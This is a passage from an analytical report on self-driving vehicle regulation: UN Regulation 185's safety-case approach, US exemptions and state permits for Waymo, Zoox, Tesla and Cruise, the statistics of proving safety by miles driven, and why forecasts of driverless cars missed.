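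The United Nations notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which started the six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect when governments are deemed to have adopted it, about 30 January 2027, unless 13 of the 62 parties to the Agreement object. That many objections are unlikely, since the countries that took part in the vote were unanimous. Any party can still choose not to apply the regulation from the date it takes effect.

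The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The maker has four main duties:

- **Safety management system.** The company must have procedures for finding and controlling risks from design through to the end of the vehicle's life, and auditors check them.
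- **Safety case.** The maker must submit a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single performance threshold.
- **Testing.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can cover thousands of rare situations, but only if the simulator behaves like the real vehicle, so the regulation also sets criteria for its credibility. Track tests can repeat a dangerous situation exactly, while road tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.
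- **Monitoring in use.** The maker must track and report how the vehicles perform after approval, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

An invented example shows how a safety case works. A maker claims that its robotaxi will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The maker assumes that the pedestrian appears at least 12 m ahead, that the system reacts in 0.5 seconds and that the car brakes at 6 m/s². At v metres per second, the car needs 0.5v + v² ÷ 12 metres to stop, so it must drive past parked vans at no more than about 34 km/h. Track tests can confirm the reaction time and the braking, and simulation can vary the pedestrian's speed and direction. Data from real streets can show whether 12 m is realistic.

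The authority's job is to look for weaknesses in the maker's argument. If the maker tested only on dry roads and a wet road cuts the braking to 4 m/s², the safe speed falls to about 29 km/h. The authority can reject the argument even if the regulation doesn't mention 29 or 34 km/h.

Such judgements need a shared interpretation of the regulation, so a separate guidance document sets its text beside explanations and examples. Experts were still revising the document in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users", which a system must take into account. Some experts asked whether that would oblige the system to react to insects. The drafters postponed the question until after the regulation's adoption.

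Mutual recognition makes the quality of the first authority more important. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on the powers of authorities also applied to countries asked to recognize an approval. Britain answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The other countries would have to accept a safety argument that they had not judged themselves. After the Dutch approval, European governments used their vote on Tesla's exemption to win a lower speed margin, but they will have no vote on an ordinary approval under Regulation 185.

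The Global Technical Regulation leaves more to each government. The United States planned to publish the draft for public comment. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 and for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A maker that satisfies the global regulation may still have to meet additional Chinese requirements.

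### Amendments to 88 other regulations

Regulation 185 covers only the driving system. The rest of the vehicle must still meet dozens of older rules, many of which refer to a driver, a driver's seat or a steering wheel. UN Regulation 12, for example, protects the driver from the steering mechanism in a crash, but a shuttle may have neither a driver nor a steering mechanism.

Expert groups reviewed the existing rules and had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations by June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They had to settle who counts as a user of the vehicle, how the vehicle monitors passengers, and how inspectors put it into a test mode when it has no ordinary controls. The crash safety working party alone approved 18 amendments in December 2025, on matters such as seat belts and frontal collisions.

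In November 2025 the French representative warned of delays and suggested splitting the amendments between two sessions (GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025)). WP.29 insisted on the June date and adopted about 90 amendments together with the new regulation.

The expert groups still had to deal with crash protection for a new vehicle category, lamps that show other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, and electromagnetic interference. They also thought that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own categories. In October 2026 another task force was still discussing changes to Regulation 154, which covers emissions and energy use.

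A forecaster who tracks only Regulation 185 could therefore get the date wrong for some vehicles. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car, with its steering wheel and seats in place, already meets most of the old rules and can probably use the new regulation early. A purpose-built shuttle without a driver's seat depends on many more of the amendments.

### Fixed limits compared with a safety case

WP.29's co-chair for the work said the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). Regulation 79, by contrast, relies mostly on fixed figures, such as its 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration.

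| | Fixed performance limits | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's work | Design to the figures and pass the prescribed tests | Identify the risks, choose the tests and justify the result |
| The authority's work | Measure the vehicle against the figures | Judge the argument and the evidence, then follow the data after approval |
| Typical mistake | Approving a vehicle that is unsafe in a situation the tests omit | Accepting a weak argument or unrepresentative data |
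| What becomes outdated | The figures in the regulation | The evidence behind each approval, and the guidance |

Fixed limits are easier to check and predict. A small company can read them and know what to build, and two authorities that measure the same car should get the same answer. A safety case demands more expertise from both the maker and the authority. It also makes the authority more dependent on the maker's data, which caused much of the argument over Tesla's approval. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes the driving skill that the UN rules require as modest. Because the rules set so few numerical thresholds, the standard in practice will depend heavily on what the first authorities accept.

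The fixed figures will almost certainly become outdated sooner than a safety-case rule, which can accommodate a faster vehicle or a new kind of software without an amendment. By 2015, Tesla's Autopilot could steer at speeds above the 12 km/h cut-off for automatic steering, which was still in force. Raising Regulation 157's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h took about 27 months.

Individual approvals may become outdated faster, because each software update can undermine the evidence behind them. German transport operators have already asked that comfort updates not trigger a new assessment of the whole system when they don't affect safety functions. The request seems reasonable, but it can be hard to show that a change to an end-to-end model didn't affect safety functions.

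A safety-case rule should shorten the part of deployment lag spent waiting for a rule and lengthen the part spent on review. RDW spent more than 18 months on Tesla's evidence, whereas the KBA approved Mercedes Drive Pilot within ten and a half months of Regulation 157 taking effect. Two cases can't establish a general difference, especially as Tesla's system did far more, but they suggest that forecasters should not expect driverless approvals to follow quickly after January 2027. Makers already preparing their evidence will have an advantage, and Guichard told AFP that a few were ready to start.

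The EU's new parking rules combine both methods. They cap the speed at 30 km/h and list test situations, such as an obstacle just after a ramp or behind a bend. But the maker declares the smallest road user its system can detect and the distance at which the car must react, and the authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The speed cap will probably last, because parking doesn't require higher speeds. Robotaxis have no similar limit on useful speed, so a fixed cap in their rules would probably need amending as soon as the vehicles improved.

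## The United States: self-certification, exemptions and state permits

No regulator approved Autopilot or Full Self-Driving before American drivers received them as software downloads. Driverless cars do need federal approval if they have no manual controls, and state approval in places such as California. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, began as a Google project in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 in Arizona, where it needed no prior approval for the vehicle.

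### Why supervised features needed no approval

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but none sets requirements for software that steers. Tesla could therefore release both systems without applying for approval. State rules did not stop it either, and California does not require an autonomous vehicle permit for Level 2 systems.

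The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, could write a standard for automated driving. But according to Sidley, federal law requires its standards to be specific and objective, so each needs a test that gives the manufacturer and the agency the same result. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that manufacturers must be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. The safety case in UN Regulation 185 doesn't fit that requirement well because an authority has to judge it. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

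NHTSA wants to finish its first performance standards for automated driving before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, a car with ordinary controls can drive itself without meeting any federal standard for how it drives.

### Standards that assume a driver

A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify. For example, Standard 135 requires a foot control for the brakes. According to Morrison, no standard requires a steering wheel, but some refer to one indirectly.

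A maker whose vehicle breaks a standard can ask for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds:

- A special exemption covers research, demonstrations and similar uses. NHTSA issued these for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. Until April 2025 it gave none to vehicles built in the United States, because its regulations were written for imports. The conditions can be strict: in one such letter NHTSA forbade both sales and paid rides.
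- A general exemption allows sale or commercial service. The maker must show, for instance, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and then publishes its decision. On safety grounds like these, federal law limits the exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker.

General exemptions have been slow. Nuro, which built small delivery vehicles with no room for a driver, applied in October 2018 and received the first exemption for an automated vehicle 16 months later, in February 2020. General Motors applied in January 2018 for a car without a steering wheel and never got a decision. It applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle-like robotaxi, and withdrew that application in 2024 after giving up on the vehicle.

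NHTSA concedes that its old method was inadequate for deciding these applications on time. It used to write one permanent set of conditions for each exempted vehicle, which is hard when the software and the area of operation keep changing, and it repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information. Since June 2025 it has based the initial conditions on what the vehicle can do now and changed them later. It also lets an exemption cover vehicles built before the grant. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cautions that exemptions still take some time.

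### Zoox asked and Tesla certified

Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with inward-facing seats and no manual controls. Zoox self-certified the vehicle in July 2022, and NHTSA began investigating that decision in March 2023. In August 2025, the agency granted Zoox a demonstration exemption and closed the investigation, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*. Zoox could then offer free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

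The commercial exemption followed within a year. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the application from 11 March to 10 April, and its grant notice took effect on 31 July. The exemption runs for two years and covers parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Paid rides in Las Vegas were due to begin on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. Zoox still needed state permission in California.

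The first paid ride came 49 months after self-certification, but most of that time can't be attributed to the regulator. Zoox didn't open free rides to the public until September 2025. From then on, it could carry passengers but wasn't allowed to charge them, so the exemption accounts for about 11 months of delay. The earlier investigation may also have slowed production, but outsiders can't estimate by how much.

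The exemption's cap on the number of vehicles may matter more than the wait for approval. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what the exemption allows.

Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, meets every applicable standard, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the car. It estimates that the audit involves about 1,000 vehicles.

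A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. They cover the foot brake, the mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, since a maker may not disable required safety equipment. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that $139 million is at stake. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and then marked its entire reply confidential.

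The cars could carry passengers before the dispute was resolved, which a type-approval country would not have allowed. Under American law, the company that reads the standards more boldly has an advantage, at least for a while. Zoox accepted a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year with its exemption, while Tesla asked for no exemption and has no cap. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab breaks a standard, Tesla faces a recall and penalties.

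NHTSA may remove much of the problem before then. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the manual brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, and it plans similar changes for mirrors, lamps and controls. Once these changes are complete, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

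### Bills in Congress

Congress has tried to write a law for automated vehicles since at least 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have raised the exemption cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year. The Senate never passed it.

The current version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set safety standards, allow vehicles without manual controls and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it in February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to reach an agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). They had not done so by June.

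A bill for driverless lorries has gone further, winning a House committee's approval in May by 62 votes to 2 as part of a $580 billion transport package. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) has a premature title, since only the committee had voted. The bill would give the transport department two years to write a standard under which makers submit a safety case, which would bring American rules for lorries close to the UN approach. The committee's chairman put off the full House vote until after the August recess, and the existing transport law is due to expire on 30 September (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*).

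### Waymo in Arizona and California

Waymo avoided the need for a federal exemption by fitting its sensors and computers to ordinary production cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals. The remaining permissions came from the states, which regulate drivers, registration, insurance and taxi services.

Arizona required very little. Waymo began driving without anyone at the wheel in a Phoenix suburb in November 2017 and received an ordinary ride-hailing permit in January 2018. It started a paid service that December, mostly with a safety driver in the car, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Waymo was therefore responsible for almost all of the 35 months between the first driverless trips and the public driverless service, because it was still improving the system and deciding how much risk to accept.

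A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them. The company usually has to get these permissions one at a time.

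The DMV had no procedure for testing without a driver until April 2018. Waymo applied that month.

| Period | What happened in California | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2018 | The DMV reviews Waymo's application to test without a driver | 6.5 | Permit |
| October 2018 to March 2022 | Waymo has the permit but keeps drivers in its San Francisco cars | 41 | Engineering and company choice |
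| March to December 2022 | Waymo carries employees without a driver, then gets permission in November for free public rides | 8.5 | Both |
| December 2022 to August 2023 | The CPUC considers Waymo's request to charge for driverless rides | 8 | Permit |

The whole path took 64 months. Agencies were considering one of these two applications for 14.5 of them, a little under a quarter. Including all of the mixed period raises the share to just over a third. The second row is the most informative, since Waymo held a permit to remove the driver for almost three and a half years without doing so in San Francisco. During that time it also applied for permits for services with a safety driver, but those applications did not prevent driverless tests.

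During the last review, San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis blocked fire engines and buses, and the CPUC postponed its vote twice before approving the expansion three to one on 10 August 2023. Later requests went faster. Waymo asked in January 2024 to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, and the CPUC agreed on 1 March.

### Cruise and the suspended permits

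The CPUC approved wider paid service for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, at the same August meeting. Cruise lost its permits 75 days later.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company had not properly told officials about the dragging.

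Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. California did not make that decision, but the state's suspension took away Cruise's main market and much of its credibility, and Cruise never resumed driverless service.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which shows that a permit also lets an authority stop a service quickly. The company has to keep meeting the permit's conditions to continue operating. Where no permit exists, the regulator has to build a case that the product is defective.

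### Autopilot and the limits of acting afterwards

NHTSA's case against Autopilot took much longer. The agency first investigated the system in 2016, after a fatal crash in Florida, and closed that inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. In August 2021 it opened another, about Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. Until an order that summer began requiring companies to report such crashes, the agency had relied on press reports, police referrals and voluntary reports from manufacturers.

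Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, 28 months into the second investigation and 98 months after it released Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On the same day it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

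Full Self-Driving has followed a similar course. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 over the system's behaviour at junctions. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another into reports that the system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road, covering about 2.9 million cars. Owners could keep using the system throughout, and the Dutch authority approved its European version while both inquiries were open.

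This record is a fair argument against relying on recalls alone, particularly when the danger comes from how people use a system. A regulator can reproduce a brake failure in a laboratory, but it needs many crashes to show that ordinary drivers stop paying attention. Europe's approval system was also weak here, since RDW approved Autopilot in 2015 on thin evidence about safety.

Action on safety problems is usually faster when one company runs the whole fleet. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also failed to stop for school buses. Robotaxis across the industry still get in the way of emergency crews, and ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a bill that would set national standards to prevent this.

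### How many miles proof takes

Under either system of regulation, deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a car is safe, as with the Dutch Tesla fleet. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show this, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet causes deaths at a rate r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without any is e^(−rN). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than the human one, that probability must be 5% or less at the human rate:

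N = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

That is about 440 million km. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A safe vehicle can also easily fail the test. A robotaxi twice as safe as a human driver would have about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement with reasonable reliability.

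Rates of less serious events can be tested over fewer miles. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the equivalent test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, since software might avoid ordinary collisions and still fail badly in unusual ones.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the national traffic death rate, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance. At the two million miles a week Waymo was driving that year, driving 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years.

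In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) counted every Waymo crash above a given severity, whoever was at fault. They compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities on similar types of road, adjusting for where in each city Waymo drives. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In the larger data set to September 2025, its rate of serious-injury crashes was about 90% below the human benchmark.

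Differences that large probably can't come from the choice of benchmark alone, but the comparison has limits:

- Human crash data are incomplete, because drivers do not report every collision to the police. The researchers corrected for this, and the size of the correction affects the result.
- The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars. A sober adult in a new car would be harder to beat.
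- Most of the miles come from a few warm cities and surface streets, so they say little about snow or motorway speeds.
- The software changes. A good record over 127 million miles combines many versions, and the latest one has driven only some of them.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addresses part of the second limit. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment.

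There have been too few deaths for a firm conclusion, and they are awkward to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymo includes this one.

### The case for not waiting

If regulators wait for proof, people die in the meantime in crashes that safer vehicles would have avoided. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), also from RAND, simulated 500 possible futures to compare allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in most of the short-term cases and in all of the long-term ones. In some cases, the difference exceeded half a million lives over 30 years.

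Whether allowing automated cars early saves more lives depends on what happens after they go on sale. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, with about 36,000 deaths at the rate RAND uses. If automated cars drive a tenth of those miles, they save 360 lives a year if they are 10% safer and 3,240 if they are 90% safer. Suppose one country allows the 10% safer cars now and another waits ten years for the 90% safer cars. If the early cars never improved, the country that waited would overtake the other in total lives saved about 15 months after it started. The country that started early stays ahead only if its cars improve during those ten years or spread through the market sooner. In RAND's model, cars improve after deployment, at speeds that vary by scenario.

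That assumption has held up fairly well for Waymo, which learned a great deal from driving without passengers or with a safety driver. But this also weakens the case for early sale, because a company can gather much of the experience before exposing the public to an unsupervised car.

In practice, a regulator also can't apply a threshold of 10% safer, because RAND's own earlier work found that confirming even a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. It would be allowing cars that might be 10% safer or might be worse. Public reaction matters too, as Kalra and Groves acknowledged. One crash, and the way Cruise reported it, ended a programme worth billions, and vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would still cause many crashes. Early deployment also puts risk on pedestrians and cyclists who never chose it, even if total risk falls.

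The RAND argument is strongest against demanding near-perfection and is a much weaker reason to skip review. By this reasoning, California's eight-month review of Waymo's paid service led to few deaths, because the fleet had only a few hundred cars. A similar delay for a fleet of several million would matter far more.

### How much of the delay permission explains

From September 2017, Texas law allowed cars without a human driver if they met basic conditions such as insurance and data recording, with no state permit or local rules. Cruise offered the state's first driverless rides to the public in Austin in December 2022, more than five years later. Together with Arizona's 35 months, this is strong evidence that engineering determined when driverless taxis first appeared in the United States.

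Permission explains more about where driverless cars appeared next. Waymo's paid driverless rides became legal in San Francisco 34 months after its public launch in Phoenix. The last permit review took 8 of those months. If the cars were good enough in March 2022, when employees began riding without a driver, permission could account for up to 16 months, nearly half the gap. In New York City, Waymo's first testing permit, in August 2025, required a person at the wheel, so permission was clearly the more immediate obstacle there.

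These estimates miss some effects on design. Google tested a small car without a steering wheel in 2015, then moved to converted production cars, which needed no exemption. General Motors spent years on vehicles that it could not deploy at scale without an exemption. Federal rules may therefore have raised the cost of robotaxis and limited their numbers without much changing the date of the first service. These effects will grow as the software improves, because a company that can safely run 10,000 purpose-built cars loses far more from a cap of 2,500 than one still testing 50.

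## Forecasts of self-driving cars and what held them back

Many forecasts from 2015 to 2019 predicted that cars would drive themselves by about 2020. Most failed because the technology wasn't good enough. A smaller group, mainly forecasts for Level 3 cars, failed because of missing rules and high cost. A few forecasts were too pessimistic.

### Promises for 2020

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The son has since turned 20 (Hawkins, 2024). In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collected bolder predictions, none of which came true. A Guardian headline of 2015 read "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver". Business Insider wrote in 2016 that "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020". Musk promised in 2019 that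 Tesla would have "over a million cars with full self-driving" within a year.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), tracks 20 predictions that carmakers, suppliers and ride-hailing companies had made by 2017 for Level 4 or Level 5 cars (Level 5 means driving anywhere without a human). Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that no company had met its date. Some had already retracted or postponed their predictions. The companies knew their own cars well, so the forecasts were probably partly advertising. When Tesla investors sued over Elon Musk's timelines, an American judge dismissed the case in 2024 and accepted Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery".

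Brooks published his own forecasts in January 2018, mostly as the earliest year something could happen. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up anywhere in a major city before 2032, but Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked like this by 2024. Brooks doesn't fully count it because remote staff help the cars. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered about 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some cars blocked junctions. If cars that get remote help count as driverless, Brooks's forecast was eight years too late.

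He was also too harsh on Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its robotaxis were not on a path to becoming a real service. By late November they were running without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida.

### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets and lost them, as he recounts in *Self driving car bets*. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. San Francisco was debatable, since Waymo and Cruise had waiting lists there and Cruise offered many customers only night rides in part of the city.

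California voted to allow wider paid service a few weeks after the deadline. *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* (Oreskovic, 2023) described the vote as carte blanche for both companies. Christiano would have lost the bet even with an earlier vote, because he would still have been about eight cities short. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and 15 by October 2026, so it reached ten roughly three years late. In July 2023 Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, which was also too early, but probably only by months.

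Forecasters did better on short-term questions about things they could count. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024) was about a service that already existed. The median answer was 4.1 states, and Waymo's five cities were in four states (Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas). Forecasters can also predict too late a date. In Metaculus' *When will WeRide begin testing their autonomous and fully driverless taxis*, 13 people gave a median of June 2025 for the Chinese company to begin tests in California, but the question resolved to April 2021.

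### Forecasts that could mean several things

In January 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla would be "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June". On 22 June about a dozen cars began carrying invited passengers with nobody at the wheel, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether a car with that employee aboard counts as "unsupervised".

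People had bet on Tesla's robotaxi launch on several websites. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*, describes a $7.2 million Polymarket market that excluded invitation-only services. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required Level 4 and no safety driver. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) had no rule for an employee in the passenger seat, a case its creator admitted nobody had anticipated. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) extends to the end of 2027 and counts services with or without a safety driver.

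| Question | Condition that mattered | Result for the June 2025 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Open to the public | 2% chance of a yes, hours before the deadline |
| Manifold, "as planned" | No safety driver, open to the public | No |
| Manifold, "level 4" | Unclear for a passenger-seat monitor | Still unresolved in 2026 |
| Good Judgment Open | Paid and open to the public, with or without a driver | Monitor makes no difference |

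The answer to the last question still depends on its wording. By November 2026 Tesla's service covered eight metropolitan areas under the question's terms, counting Dallas and Fort Worth as one and including the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car has a driver. In 2025 the crowd had put a 55% probability on five or fewer.

A forecast from the think tank RethinkX is even harder to check, because no one can tell when the change it predicts was supposed to start. Electric Cars Report (2017) summarised the think tank's prediction that "the approval of autonomous vehicles" would set off a rush by ride-sharing companies and cut America's passenger vehicles from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. The United States has no single approval of that kind, so the event could be Texas's law of 2017, California's vote of 2023 or something that hasn't happened yet.

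Asking separately about capability and law avoids much of this trouble, because either can come first:

| Function and date | Did a working product exist? | Did the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in Texas, end of 2020 | No, the first public rides came in December 2022 | Yes, since September 2017 |
| Level 3 car in a German traffic jam, end of 2019 | Probably, since Audi had planned production from 2018 | No, the UN rule took effect in January 2021 |
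| Paid ride in a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas, end of 2025 | Yes, Zoox had carried the public for free since September | No, the federal exemption came in July 2026 |

A question about "commercial availability" resolves no in all three rows, so the answer doesn't identify the cause. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The question resolved no, although Motional's *An Extraordinarily Ordinary Moment* (2021) had announced driverless tests on the city's roads more than three years earlier. Those tests didn't show that Motional had a product ready for sale, either. Major (2026), in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*, still described Motional's commercial driverless service as coming "later this year", five years after the tests.

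### Sorting the misses by cause

For each missed forecast, the table lists the cause that would have led to the miss even without the others. This is a judgement, and cases with mixed causes could be classified differently.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Business Insider: 10 million self-driving cars | 2020 | One small public driverless service, in Arizona | System not good enough |
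| Early 2016 | Christiano: ride sharing in ten US cities | July 2023 | One clear case | System not good enough |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | System not good enough |
| 2017 | Audi: Level 3 in the A8 | From 2018 | Never sold | No rule, then cost and demand |
| 2019 | Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | System not good enough |
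| 2024 | Mercedes: Level 3 at 130 km/h | By 2030 | Not yet due, but Mercedes dropped the slower version in 2026 | Cost and demand |
| July 2025 | Musk: robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars | Mostly the system |

Musk's coast-to-coast drive is the clearest case because no regulator could have stopped it. It was a demonstration, and a driver could legally have sat behind the wheel the whole way.

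Technology almost as clearly held Cruise back in 2018, even though its owner, General Motors, was waiting for the federal regulator to approve a car without a steering wheel. Efrati reported in *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* that people still had to grab the wheel of Cruise's test cars in San Francisco to avoid collisions. Someone with direct knowledge of the technology expected wide use in major cities to take about a decade. Quick approval would have released a car that wasn't ready.

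Cost is harder to separate from capability. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) lists Amazon's abandoned home-delivery robots among the projects that proved too expensive, and adds that the task was "too hard for now". The two reasons can overlap, because a robot that often needs human help is also expensive to run. Cost more clearly held back Level 3 cars, at least in Germany after January 2023.

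Some forecasts assumed growth so fast that no particular obstacle is needed to explain a shortfall. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research predicting that shared self-driving electric cars would account for a quarter of all miles driven in the U.S. by 2030. That is about 825 billion miles a year, some 8,000 times the annual distance Waymo was covering in 2025.

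### "Pending regulatory approval"

Companies often attach "pending regulatory approval", or a similar phrase, to a launch date. Approval is the real obstacle if the product already works where no approval is needed, or if the company has applied and launches soon after it is approved. Musk's statements usually meet neither condition.

In June 2016, Elon Musk predicted complete autonomy in less than two years and allowed at least another year for regulators to approve it. Estimating the technology and the law separately was sensible, but the technology did not arrive on time, so the year he allowed for regulators never began. In April 2020 he called regulatory approval "the big unknown" for robotaxis that year, although Texas already allowed driverless cars without a state permit. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service there until June 2025.

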